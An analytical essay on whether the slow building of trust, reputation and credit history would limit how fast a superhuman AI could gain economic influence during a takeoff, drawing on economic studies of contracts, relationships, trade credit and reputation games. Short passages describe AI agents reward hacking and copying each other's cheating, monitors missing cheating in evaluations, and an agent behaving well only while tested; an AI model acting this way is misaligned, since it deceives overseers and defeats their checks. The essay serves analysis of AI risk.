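# Trust, Reputation and Credit History as a Limit on How Fast AI Can Act

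## The claim that trust sets a speed limit

Forecasts of how quickly artificial intelligence will change the world are usually based on how quickly AI systems improve. One objection is that large loans, leases, supply contracts and alliances depend on trust, which people extend to parties with a track record, and a track record takes years to build however clever the newcomer is. If so, even an AI far more capable than any human would have to wait before it could do much that mattered. The delay would be important for AI safety, because a government has more chance to notice and correct a dangerous system if its influence grows over a decade rather than a month.

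In an invented case, an AI system that can plan a factory better than any living engineer starts work on the first of the month. By the thirty-first it needs a $200 million loan, a ten-year lease on a factory, and a contract under which a supplier ships motors now and gets paid in 90 days. The bank asks for several years of accounts. The landlord asks for references from previous landlords. The supplier phones two competitors, and neither has heard of the applicant. The business plan is sound, and the bank's credit officer may think it the best she has ever read. But a good plan is evidence of ability, and she worries about what the borrower will do once it has the money. She would like to see a loan that this borrower took out five years ago and repaid, which the AI can't produce however much thinking it does this month.

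### Takeoff and serial bottlenecks

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and influence. Its speed is measured by how long this takes, and estimates range from days to decades. In January 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff speed. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary, he estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. The model's calendar dates have aged badly, but its durations still give a sense of scale. In a four-year takeoff, a requirement for six months of good conduct would be a minor obstacle, but a five-year credit history would take longer to build than the whole takeoff.

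Davidson counted a job as automatable once AI was in theory smart enough to do it, so his three years measure ability. Trust affects influence more directly than ability, because an applicant refused by a bank is still as capable as before. A refusal can also slow the growth of ability, but only where that growth needs something the bank would have paid for, such as a chip factory.

A *serial bottleneck* is a step that must finish before the next can start, and that extra workers or faster thinking can't shorten. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone taking the plans for a stealth bomber back to ancient Rome. Even if every Roman were eager to help, building it would take centuries, because they would first need a coal industry, then oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchips. Believers in a fast takeoff reply that a sufficiently intelligent builder would find a shorter route.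 In the trust argument, the bottleneck is a lender's willingness to lend, and believers in a fast takeoff can raise the same objection.

### Trust, track record, reputation, credit history, relationship

The argument depends on distinguishing trust, reputation and credit history, which everyday speech treats as much the same thing. *Trust* is the willingness to let another party act where it could harm you and you cannot fully check or compel it. The last condition matters because a bank that holds gold worth more than the loan can keep the gold if the borrower vanishes, so it hardly needs to trust the borrower.

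A *track record* is the observable history of how a party behaved in past dealings. A *reputation* is what others believe about that party's reliability, based on its track record and on what third parties say. A reputation may not match the track record. A workshop may have honoured its contracts for thirty years and be unknown outside its own town, while a swindler may have an excellent reputation until the scheme collapses. A *credit history* is a formal track record of borrowing and repayment that lenders consult. It covers only borrowing, so a tenant who has always paid her rent on time but never borrowed has a good track record and almost no credit history. A *relationship* consists of repeated dealings between two particular parties, with the knowledge and expectations these create. Relationships are hard to transfer, so what a bank manager has learned about a client over ten years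 is of little use to another bank.

Economists use some of these words differently. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Luís Cabral (2005) reserved "trust" for when people expect a party to *do* something and "reputation" for when they believe a party to *be* something. In his sense of trust, the bank expects repayment because a borrower that defaults would lose future loans. In his sense of reputation, the bank has revised its beliefs each time it observed the borrower and has concluded that the borrower is reliable.

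Cabral's lending example shows how the trust mechanism works. A borrower takes $1, invests it at a return of R and owes interest at a rate of r. Repaying the loan leaves the borrower R − r, and running off with the money leaves $1. With a return of 25% and interest of 5%, the borrower earns 20 cents by repaying and a dollar by stealing, so in a one-off deal a purely self-interested borrower steals and a sensible bank refuses to lend. Suppose instead that the deal recurs every period and the bank cuts the borrower off for good after one default. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the borrower gives to a payoff one period away compared with the same payoff today. Honesty is then worth (R − r)/(1 − δ), which is at least the $1 from stealing whenever δ ≥ 1 + r − R. With the figures above, the bank can safely lend to any borrower whose δ is 0.8 or more.

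In this model, the bank lends in the first period to a borrower with no history, because the borrower has a future it doesn't want to lose. The bank must know how much the borrower cares about that future, and whether the borrower could come back under another name after a default. It has a fair idea of both for a human firm. For a new kind of AI it may have no idea of either, so it looks for a record instead. The need for a history therefore comes from the lender's ignorance about the borrower, and any other way of reducing that ignorance would weaken the need.

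Not all trust depends on people knowing each other. Social Capital Research's *Trust and trustworthiness* distinguishes the trust between people who know each other well, which rests on reputation and experience, from a more impersonal trust between strangers, which can arise from socialisation and institutions. People rely on impersonal trust when they hand their savings to bank clerks they have never met. Anyone who thinks trust will slow AI down has to explain why an AI could not gain this impersonal trust too.

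### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. Consequential deals require trust.
2. That trust rests on a track record or a relationship.
3. Building a track record or a relationship takes calendar time that intelligence, money and parallel effort barely shorten.
4. An AI starts without a track record or relationships, and cannot use someone else's.
5. Consequential deals lie on the critical path of a takeoff, meaning the chain of steps whose combined length fixes the earliest possible finish.

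It follows that a takeoff cannot finish sooner than the time an AI needs to earn the trust that those deals require.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the bank will lend against collateral alone, premise 1 fails for that loan and the AI can borrow this month. If ten thousand small transactions completed in a week would satisfy the supplier as well as ten years of trading, premise 3 fails. If an established manufacturer signs the lease on the AI's behalf, premise 4 fails. If the AI can make most of its progress through research in a data centre its owner already runs, premise 5 fails, and the other four could be true without slowing the takeoff.

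The premises are also matters of degree, especially premise 3. "Barely shorten" could mean that a superhuman negotiator cuts five years to four, or to six months. Only the four-year figure would trouble someone who expects a takeoff to last three or four years.

Premise 4 already has a small real-life counterpart. Andon Labs, a startup that hands real businesses to AI agents to see how they behave, has a convenience store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the company's two founders signed the lease and then gave Luna its instructions. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs also signed the lease for its café in Stockholm, then handed it to an agent called Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed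 an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona, with a budget of $21,000, arranged electricity and internet on its own, secured permits for outdoor seating, and opened commercial accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries.

The leases are weak evidence for either side of the debate over fast takeoff. A sceptic can point out that a human or a company backed each of the long commitments, while someone on the other side can reply that the company's signature spared the agents years of earning a landlord's confidence. But an AI has no legal standing to sign a lease, and the landlords may never have had to consider whether they trusted it. The bread accounts are weak evidence for a similar reason. A wholesaler may supply a café because it has a signed lease and a company behind it, without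 trusting the agent that places the orders.

### Who has argued what

The oldest relevant statement is from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who in 2014 gave five reasons on the news site Vox not to fear rule by machines. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) quotes the fourth: "To get power, relationships are more important than intelligence." Lee pointed to recent American presidents and remarked that scientists, philosophers and chess prodigies do not run societies. He argued that any plausible takeover would need thousands of people to cooperate, and he saw no reason why a computer would be better than a human scientist at recruiting them for an evil plot. His argument is close to the first two premises, applied to political power rather than commerce. Lee did not say how long an AI would need to form the necessary relationships, so a person could accept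 his argument and still think it might take only a fortnight.

Lee later wrote an essay on superintelligence for the newsletter Understanding AI, and the most quotable version of premise 4 appears in the comments beneath it. One commenter writes that people are easiest to persuade when they are talking to someone they trust and feel connected to, and that "An AI starts off with no friends". The commenter is probably Lee, since the reply answers a reader on the essay's behalf, but this is unconfirmed. Another reply in the thread comes closest to a claim about speed. That commenter concedes that an AI could persuade a company's employees to share the knowledge scattered among them, but not much faster than a human could. If a stranger began asking a whole workforce oddly specific questions, the commenter argues, the company would soon tell its staff to stop answering.

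One reader of the essay objected that an AI with any use for money could earn some and then pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Another asked what difference it would make if a superintelligence had to spend a few years getting people it had duped into political office. The second objection accepts that there would be a delay but denies that this is reassuring. It is a strong objection to treating the slow growth of trust as proof of safety, but a much weaker one to the narrower claim about speed, because a few years is roughly the difference between a fast takeoff and a slow one.

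The remark about friends is about persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a related point, that evolution should have made it hard for short interactions with untrusted parties to change what people do in important matters, whereas friends and partners probably have much more influence. The speed-limit argument does not depend on AI being bad at persuasion. The credit officer in the invented case was fully persuaded that the plan was good. She declined because she could not tell how the borrower would behave afterwards, and a more eloquent applicant might have made her more nervous.

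In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the researcher Katja Grace (2022) called AI systems "intrinsically untrustworthy" as employees, because nobody understands them well enough to be clear about their values or to predict their behaviour in a given case. Grace argued that an AI with slightly wrong values does the job slightly worse, and that even one with the right values is a risk to use because its employer cannot verify them. Grace treated this as one factor among several and allowed that AI might be useful enough for employers to accept the risk anyway.

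Grace's version of the problem is hard to reconcile with premise 3. If the problem is that nobody can inspect an AI's values, ten years of good behaviour may not solve it, since a system with bad values could behave well for that long. But a reliable method of inspection might solve it in an afternoon. The problem could therefore last much longer than it would under the speed-limit argument, or end much sooner.

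Elsewhere in the same essay, Grace doubted that intelligence wins out over other advantages, such as money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. She wrote that AI systems are not guaranteed to have these in abundance. To support her doubt about intelligence, she offered a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Differences among humans may be a poor guide to a machine well outside the human range, though Grace anticipated a version of that complaint and answered that the gap between mediocre and top human performance is often large. She also observed that what a person can draw from society varies with their role, relationships and rights, so people could limit an AI's power by not giving it much of a role. She did not say in these passages how long trust takes to build.

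The full argument is a reconstruction, since none of these writers states all five premises. Lee and Grace supply most of the material for premises 1 and 2. The point about missing friends in premise 4 comes from the comment thread, which also hints at premise 3. None of them clearly states premise 5, although the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, share its general outlook. Refuting the five-step version would therefore not refute much of what Lee and Grace wrote, because neither was trying to estimate how many years anything would take.

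## Which deals need trust and which can run on security

The first two premises are that consequential deals require trust and that this trust rests on a track record or a relationship. Sociologists were collecting evidence for both decades before anyone applied them to AI. Some of the best evidence concerns firms that could have relied on a contract but did not.

### Handshakes in Wisconsin

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 managers and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. When a delivery was late or a customer no longer wanted an order, the two sides usually worked something out by telephone, often without looking at what they had signed. The ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellations all expected to be free to drop an order if they paid the seller's main expenses,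 although the law entitled the seller to its lost profit as well. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," one of them explained. Often there was no contract. A packaging manufacturer audited a few days' orders from each of four years in the 1950s and found that in 59.5% to 75% of them, depending on the year, it had failed to agree terms with the customer or to form a binding contract.

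Firms could do this because cheating hurt the cheater in other ways. A supplier that let a customer down lost the next order, and purchasing agents gossiped. A buyer that paid late risked a bad report from Dun and Bradstreet, a credit-rating service. The salesman and the purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay* (Klein, 2013) quotes the economist Oliver Williamson, who concluded that businesses settle more of these disputes by "private ordering" than by going to court.

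Macaulay's evidence supports premise 1 less strongly than this suggests. He pointed out that a buyer can test most manufactured goods, so a firm that never reads the contract can still check the goods. The managers were also most careful about contracts in the deals that mattered most. When the Empire State Building changed hands for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers acting for 34 parties produced a 400-page contract. Firms also planned in detail where the work was long and complex, or where a default could do great damage. A sceptic of fast takeoff needs trust to matter most in large deals, but Macaulay's managers relied on it most freely in routine ones. The sceptic can reply that a contract is worth only the damages a court will award, and Macaulay remarked that a firm that wins its case may get "vindication but not much money".

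### Close ties in the New York dress trade

Economic sociologists use the word *embeddedness* for the way social relationships shape economic decisions. Mark Granovetter made the case for it in a 1985 article, and Brian Uzzi built on it in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996). On this account, personal relationships do more to keep trading partners honest than clever institutions or general morality. People prefer to deal with someone they know. Failing that, they ask a friend who knows the person, and they rely on general reputation only when they have nothing better. If this is right, an AI with a flawless public record would still lack the kind of evidence that people value most.

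Uzzi spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 New York clothing firms. He chose a trade where economists would least expect relationships to matter, since starting a firm cost little and a manufacturer had hundreds of interchangeable contractors to sew its dresses. The managers still distinguished their "market" relationships, which were about price, from their "special" ones. One chief executive gave an example of what the special ones were for. A manufacturer sends a contractor fabric for 500 garments and gets 480 back. The contractor or the trucker may have stolen the rest, or the manufacturer may have sent too little fabric. A contract doesn't help, because nobody can prove what happened.

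Most special relationships began through a mutual friend or an earlier personal tie, and few grew out of dealings between strangers. One contractor cut garments for a woman at 40 cents each, when the work was worth 80, because a mutual friend had asked him to help her. He knew nothing about her finances. General reputation mattered less than Uzzi had expected, because firms came and went and the gossip was contradictory. One interviewee complained that manufacturers could "play hit-and-run for years" before word got around.

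Uzzi then studied which contractors survived 1991, when 125 of 484 closed, using trade-union records that showed where firms sent their work. Firms with closer ties were more likely to survive, up to a threshold beyond which the chance of survival fell. His explanation was that firms that trade only within a small circle stop hearing about new methods and may feel obliged to support partners they can't afford to support. Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, added that such firms become vulnerable to outside shocks. He acknowledged that the records could not show whether close ties helped firms survive, since a reliable firm may both survive and attract close partners.

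A newcomer to the dress trade could also find plenty of work without having relationships with manufacturers. More than 80% of the links from manufacturers to contractors carried a tenth or less of the manufacturer's business, which Uzzi counted as arm's-length trade. But a contractor without relationships was less likely to survive, and it missed the favours and early warnings that manufacturers kept for their friends.

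### Kenyan roses and the price of a promise

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) measures how much a relationship is worth in money for Kenyan growers who export roses to foreign wholesalers. Courts can hardly enforce deals in this trade. A buyer could refuse to pay and claim that the roses had arrived wilted, the grower could insist that they had left in perfect condition, and the roses would have rotted long before a judge could inspect them. Only 32 of the 74 exporters surveyed had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality and delivery dates.

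Auction prices make it possible to measure what a rose grower's relationship with a buyer is worth, because the grower could sell at the Dutch flower auctions instead. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* gives the example of a grower who sells roses to a European florist for $10,000 around Valentine's Day, when the auction would have paid $25,000. Nothing compels the grower to honour the arrangement, so the relationship must be worth at least the $15,000 the grower gives up.

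The buyer is also tempted to cheat, because it could take the roses and not pay. Let q be the number of roses, w the agreed price and p the auction price. By cheating, the buyer would gain wq and the grower would gain (p − w)q. Each stays honest only if it would lose at least that much by ending the relationship. The relationship's combined future value to both sides must therefore be at least wq + (p − w)q, which equals pq, the auction value of the roses. The agreed price doesn't affect this total, because paying the grower more reduces the grower's gain from cheating by exactly as much as it increases the buyer's.

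Macchiavello and Morjaria used the highest weekly pq in each season, most often from the week of Valentine's Day, as the relationship's minimum value. For the average relationship, this minimum was 3.84 times an average week's sales between the two firms.

The same formula can be used to test whether too little trust was limiting trade. If a relationship can withstand only so much temptation, then when auction prices rise 10%, the two firms should trade about 10% fewer roses, so that pq stays the same. The researchers estimated a drop of a little over 9%, though with a wide margin of error. This is good evidence for a version of premise 1. Firms that already dealt with each other regularly, and wanted to trade more, limited their deals to the size their relationship could support.

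That size grew with experience. When Macchiavello and Morjaria compared the same relationship across seasons, a doubling of past shipments went with a value roughly half as high again. They explain this as learning. Suppose the buyer begins by giving a probability of θ₀ that the grower is reliable, and an unreliable grower fails on any one shipment with probability λ. After τ deliveries without a failure, the buyer's confidence is

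θ₀ / (θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)(1 − λ)^τ).

If the buyer starts out 50% confident and the failure rate is 5%, confidence rises to 74% after 20 good deliveries, 96% after 60 and more than 99% after 100. The formula counts deliveries and ignores time, so 100 deliveries in a month would build as much confidence as 100 in two years. Real buyers may not think that way. The researchers got similar results when they measured a relationship's age in days, but in their data the number of deliveries and the number of days mostly rise together.

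Ethnic violence in Kenya after the disputed presidential election at the end of December 2007 provided a test of the explanation. In the rose-growing regions where it broke out, exporters lost half their workers on average and could replace hardly any of them. None of the exporters surveyed had expected the violence, and with Valentine's Day a few weeks away, those affected had to choose whose supply to cut. They reduced their sales to the auctions by about half and their sales to direct buyers by only about 16%, even though the auctions were then paying more than most direct buyers.

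During the riots, exporters delivered more reliably to direct buyers the more shipments the two firms had already completed, up to about 500. Beyond that, reliability fell. The researchers' explanation is that a new buyer was not yet worth much effort, while a buyer with a few hundred past shipments was valuable but still unsure of the exporter, so a missed delivery might have ended the relationship. They argue that the oldest customers already knew the exporter was reliable and would blame the riots. The pattern did not appear in regions that escaped the violence.

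The 500 is a count of shipments, so the time needed to reach it depended on how often a pair of firms traded. A pair that shipped once a week would have needed almost ten years, while one that shipped six times a week would have needed about 19 months. The far side of the curve also raises a concern for AI safety, because the exporters with the longest records would have suffered least from letting a buyer down.

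### Who pays first for frozen chicken

*Poultry in Motion* (Antràs and Foley, 2015) uses the records of a single American company that sold about $7 billion of frozen and refrigerated food, mostly poultry, to more than 140 countries between 1996 and 2009. The records include how the customer paid for each shipment. Under *cash in advance*, the customer pays before the goods leave. On *open account*, the customer pays some time after they arrive, usually within 30 days, so the exporter is in effect lending the customer the value of the shipment. Each method accounted for a little over 40% of sales, and banks handled the payments for most of the rest.

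Customers paid cash in advance in 59.4% of transactions until their total purchases reached $25,000. That share fell steadily as total purchases rose, reaching 10.7% once they passed $5 million. Customers who have to pay first may buy less, which would produce the same pattern without any trust building up. Antràs and Foley therefore also followed individual customers over time, and found that these customers moved towards paying later.

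Their scale measures volume rather than years. A customer buying $100,000 of chicken a week would pass $5 million within its first year, while one buying $25,000 a month would take almost 17 years. On this evidence, an AI could get better terms sooner by ordering more, if it could pay for the early orders in advance and had a use for the chicken.

Antràs and Foley also give a reason why the exporter didn't test new customers by shipping to them on credit. Margins in the industry were around 3% to 4%, so one customer that took a shipment and disappeared without paying would erase the profit on 24 to 32 shipments of the same size. Often more than a third of one year's buyers did not return the next, so the exporter might not have kept good customers long enough to recover the cost of testing them.

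The customer's country made an even larger difference than its history. Customers in common-law countries paid in advance for 4.0% of sales, compared with 63.8% in civil-law countries. Legal tradition is a crude stand-in for how well courts enforce contracts, but three other measures of enforcement gave similar results. These results make Premise 2 look weaker. The exporter readily gave credit where it expected a country's institutions to make customers pay, and an AI operating through a company that creditors can sue would presumably benefit from the same expectation.

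### How strangers trade

The poultry exporter had no reason to trust its newest customers, but it shipped their chicken because they had already paid. Strangers trade this way every day by using *security*, which means anything that protects a party without trust. If security can cover large deals as well as small ones, premise 1 is false.

Prepayment puts all the risk on the buyer, since the seller could keep the money or ship bad goods. With *collateral*, the borrower pledges something the lender can sell after a default. In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the goods arrive as promised. With a *letter of credit*, the importer's bank promises, before anything ships, to pay the exporter if the goods go out as specified. The exporter ships them and sends the bank documents that prove it, the bank pays, and the importer repays the bank. The exporter now has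 to trust a bank, which is usually easier than trusting a customer it has never met.

Williamson used *hostage* for something a party would lose by cheating, even if the other side has no use for it. A supplier that spends $3 million on moulds for one customer's product has given a hostage, because the moulds are scrap if the customer leaves. A deposit that a software agent forfeits if it misbehaves would serve the same purpose.

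Security can also replace part of the trust a deal needs. In Cabral's lending example, a borrower with a dollar of the bank's money earns 20 cents by repaying and a dollar by running off with it. If the borrower has pledged collateral worth C dollars, running off earns it only 1 − C. A borrower that will never need another loan then repays if C is at least 0.80. One that hopes to keep borrowing repays if C is at least 1 − 0.20/(1 − δ), where δ is again the weight it gives to a payoff one period away. The bank needs collateral of 60 cents when δ is 0.5, 20 cents when it is 0.75, and none when it is 0.8. A bank that doesn't know a new borrower's δ can ask for the full 80 cents and accept less as it learns. The poultry exporter treated its customers in much the same way.

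The Dutch flower auctions go further and remove most of the need for trust on both sides. The auction house inspects and grades the roses, takes the money from the winning bidder's account immediately and passes it to the exporter, less a commission. Exporters don't promise to deliver on a particular date. Of about 100 established Kenyan exporters, only 56 had a regular direct buyer. An unknown AI running a rose farm could presumably sell its first crop at auction for the same price as anyone else's roses of that grade.

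It could not get a commitment there. Direct buyers wanted reliable supplies all year, often to combine with flowers from other regions in bouquets, and growers wanted steady orders so that they could plan. Firms on both sides put up with the trouble of a relationship to get these commitments. Security works best when the exchange is over in a day, but many of the deals a fast-growing AI would want, such as a ten-year lease, consist mainly of promises about the future.

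### What security costs

Security ties up money. A firm that buys $10 million of goods a year and pays for them 60 days before it can resell them has about $1.6 million tied up at any time. At 12% interest, this costs it almost $200,000 a year. Paying in advance also makes the firm more vulnerable when money is short. After the 2008 financial crisis began, the poultry exporter's customers that always paid before shipment cut their purchases by 17.3 percentage points more than those that always paid afterwards.

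Letters of credit carry high bank fees, and they covered only 5.5% of the poultry exporter's sales. They also shift the risk of nonpayment from the exporter to the bank, which must collect from the importer. A bank would probably ask an AI with no credit history to deposit the whole amount first, so the letter of credit would need as much capital as prepayment, plus the fee.

Collateral is worth only what the lender could sell it for. Antràs and Foley mention that banks seem to value food less than oil as collateral, because food is harder to resell if a deal falls through. Specialised machinery has the same drawback. Suppose the $200 million in the invented case was to pay for equipment that would sell for $80 million second-hand. The equipment could secure $80 million of the loan, and the AI's owner would need other security for the remaining $120 million.

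The AI could try to earn the money instead, by paying in advance for everything and reinvesting its profits. If it started with $1 million and made 4% on each 60-day cycle of buying and selling, it would need about 22 years to reach $200 million. At 20% a cycle, it would need a little under five. An AI that runs on security is therefore limited by capital instead of trust. That could slow it just as much if it starts with little money, but not if its owner is already rich.

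Some deals also can't be secured by any amount of money. A deposit deters cheating only if someone can prove that cheating took place. If a cheat gains G and the victim can prove it with probability p, the deposit has to be at least G/p. For example, if a dress contractor steals 20 garments worth $50 each, and the manufacturer can prove one such theft in 20, deterring the $1,000 theft takes a $20,000 deposit on an order worth $25,000. The contractor then has to trust the manufacturer, who might invent a theft to keep a deposit that large. Escrow has the same problem, because the escrow agent doesn't know whom to pay if nobody can tell whether the roses had wilted before they arrived.

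Some deals can be verified, but only after years. *Verification lag* is the time between a deal and the point when one side can tell whether the other kept to it. A mistake in a bridge's design might take 15 years to show, and a deposit against it would have to stay locked up the whole time. In other deals, the possible damage is larger than anything a newcomer could pledge. A hospital that lets a contractor into its patient records faces this risk even if the contract is worth only a few thousand dollars.

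Price is therefore a poor guide to how much trust a deal needs. A company with good surveyors and 100 lawyers can buy a skyscraper from someone it dislikes, but it might hesitate for months before giving a stranger its payroll password.

### Insuring an agent with no history

Macaulay listed insurance among the ways firms protect themselves against broken contracts, and it would suit an AI agent that is short of capital. An agent that could not put up a $1 million deposit might pay an insurer a small fraction of that to cover claims against it. But insurers usually set prices from past losses on similar policies, and there are none for a new kind of agent. If the insurer can only estimate that the yearly chance of a $1 million claim is between 0.1% and 5%, its expected cost is between $1,000 and $50,000 a year. A cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range or cap the payout,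 so a reliable agent could face a high premium or limited cover because it has no history. The insurer could narrow the range by testing the agent before selling the policy, but this would help more with honest mistakes than with an agent that behaves well only when it knows someone is testing it.

Insuring AI agents is even harder when many of them are copies of the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. But if they all run on the same model and fail for the same reason, it may see no claims for decades and then 10,000 in one week. Covering agents that run on different models would help, as would a low limit on each payout. This gives insurers a reason to start with small, frequent losses, where a history builds up quickly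 and one bad week can't ruin them. Such a policy would be little help to an AI that wants to borrow $200 million.

### Sorting the deals

Whether a deal needs trust depends largely on which side of it the AI is on. An AI whose owner has cash can buy almost anything that is for sale, because the seller takes no risk once it has the money. In the invented case, the motor supplier would stop calling its competitors if the AI offered to pay on delivery instead of after 90 days. The landlord might accept a large deposit. The bank is the hardest to satisfy, because a borrower with enough cash to fully secure a $200 million loan would have little need to borrow.

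The table sorts deals from the newcomer's point of view. "Record" in the last column means a track record or a relationship, and a newcomer with neither would need an established firm to vouch for it.

| What the newcomer wants to do | What protects the other side | What the deal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buy parts, electricity or computing time and pay first | The seller already has the money | No trust |
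| Sell graded goods at an auction | The auction house inspects the goods and handles the payment | No trust |
| Sell goods that the buyer can test on arrival | Escrow | Security |
| Import goods and pay on shipment | A letter of credit, with a deposit at the bank | Security |
| Rent ordinary premises | A deposit or rent in advance | Security |
| Borrow against assets that are easy to resell | Collateral | Security |
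| Buy on 90 days' credit with nothing pledged | The buyer's past payments | Record |
| Promise steady supplies of perishable goods | The seller's past deliveries | Record |
| Borrow far more than its assets would fetch | The borrower's past repayments | Record |
| Do work whose faults take years to appear | The results of its earlier work | Record |
| Control a client's accounts, data or systems | Its conduct when it had similar access | Record |

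## Whether a track record takes years or only many cases

A bank that asks for several years of accounts is partly trying to learn what the borrower is like. It may also worry about a harder problem, that the borrower is behaving well only until there is more to steal. If the bank wanted only information, a newcomer could supply it by completing enough deals, and premise 3 would hold only if completing them took years.

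### Ninety clean deals

In the Kenyan rose example, half of all newcomers are reliable and never fail, while the other half fail 5% of their deals. Macchiavello and Morjaria's formula applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence. After each clean deal, the buyer multiplies the odds that the newcomer is reliable by 1/0.95. The odds start at 1 to 1, and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, so the newcomer needs ln 99 / ln(1/0.95), or about 90, clean deals in a row.

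Now suppose the verification lag is 30 days, so the buyer has to wait that long after each deal to learn whether the newcomer honoured it. A newcomer that waits for each result before starting the next deal needs 2,700 days, or more than seven years, to build a record of 90 deals. One that does ten at a time needs nine months, and one that does all 90 at once needs 30 days.

The number of clean deals needed depends mainly on how often the unreliable newcomers fail. Seven deals are enough if those newcomers fail half the time, but it takes 458 if they fail 1% of the time and about 4,600 if they fail 0.1% of the time. The buyer's initial suspicion matters much less. A buyer who starts out believing that only one newcomer in 100 is reliable, instead of one in two, needs to see 180 clean deals instead of 90. A credit officer who deeply distrusted AI at first could still come to trust it fairly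 quickly if she revised her opinion this way.

If reliable newcomers also fail 1% of the time, the buyer needs 112 clean deals, and each failure adds another 39. The buyer may also miss some failures. If it misses half of them, an unreliable newcomer seems to fail only 2.5% of the time, and the buyer needs 182 clean deals instead of the original 90. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it measured how often AI models cheat in its evaluations. It used another AI model to read each model's reasoning and actions, and warned in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that this monitor may miss some cheating, so the true rates could be higher.

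A newcomer can't get a result before the verification lag is over, however many deals it does at once. An AI could design 10,000 bridges in 2026, but if design faults take 15 years to show, nobody would know how good the bridges were until 2041.

### When ninety deals are worth one

The 30-day shortcut works only if the deals are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose all of an unreliable AI's failures come from one hidden flaw, such as mishandling sudden price rises. Each month there is a 5% chance that prices jump. If they do, all the AI's deals that month fail, and otherwise they all succeed. Over many years this AI fails 5% of its deals, just like the unreliable newcomers above. But it has a 95% chance of completing 90 deals in one month without a failure, so a clean month should raise the buyer's confidence that an AI is reliable only from 50%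 to about 51%. A thousand deals in that month would raise it no further. To reach 99%, the buyer needs 90 clean months, or seven and a half years.

Most real cases lie in between. Survey statisticians use a formula for how many independent observations would give as much information as n correlated ones: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two. They designed it for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide here. But if ρ is 0.1, 90 deals give about as much information as nine independent ones, and a million deals give about as much as ten.

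AI agents' failures can also be connected because the agents copy each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if they saw a cheat labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

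A customer who gave 90 jobs to 90 agents that could read each other's work would therefore have far fewer than 90 independent tests. All the jobs might go well because no agent happened to cheat early on. Testing each agent alone would be a poor guide to how they would behave together.

The best reason for a lender to care about years as such is that a longer record usually covers more varied conditions. A firm that has traded for ten years has probably been through a recession, a change of managers and a few price shocks, while one that has done the same number of deals in a month has faced only that month's conditions. An AI could get some of this variety faster by trading in 50 countries at once, since a drought in one and a dock strike in another would test it in different ways. It would still have to wait for a global recession, which happens about once a decade.

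### A limit on how long customers can doubt

Game theory gives some support to counting deals rather than years. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. An example is a butcher whose customers each come only once. Each morning he stocks good or bad meat, that day's customer decides whether to buy without knowing which, and by evening the whole town knows. Economists call the policy he would most like to commit to, here always stocking good meat, his *Stackelberg strategy*. The customers think there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that he is the kind of butcher who follows this policy whatever the temptation.

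Levine and Fudenberg proved that if customers see even a small chance that a butcher is committed to a policy, and he is patient enough, then in any equilibrium he earns at least nearly as much as if he could bind himself to it. In *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Manea contrasts this with an earlier result for a game in which everyone knows exactly what a long-lived player, such as the butcher, wants. Many outcomes are then possible, including some that are much worse for him.

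The reason is that customers can doubt an honest butcher only so many times. Let μ be the probability they first give to his being the committed kind, and suppose a customer buys if she thinks the chance of good meat is at least π. A customer who stays away must think the chance is below π. If the meat turns out to be good, the town has seen something happen that it thought had a probability below π, and that a committed butcher was certain to do. Bayes' rule then multiplies the town's belief that he is committed by more than 1/π. Since no probability can exceed 1, the number of customers who stay away can't be more than

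ln μ / ln π.

If μ is 1% and π is 80%, the limit is 20 customers. If μ is one in a million, it is 61.

These limits are on the number of rounds, and a round could last a year or an hour. Doubtful rounds also cost less when they are shorter. If the butcher values future income at roughly 10% less for each year he has to wait for it, 20 rounds without a sale could cost him 85% of the value of his business when a round lasts a year, but less than 4% when it lasts a week.

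Lending is different because the bank decides first. Levine and Fudenberg noted that their result needs changing when the players don't move at the same time, since different strategies may then look alike to an observer. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. After 20 refusals, an honest applicant and a dishonest one have the same empty record, and under the theory the bank could refuse both forever. An AI in that position could do any number of deals in parallel, but only after somebody agreed to the first ones.

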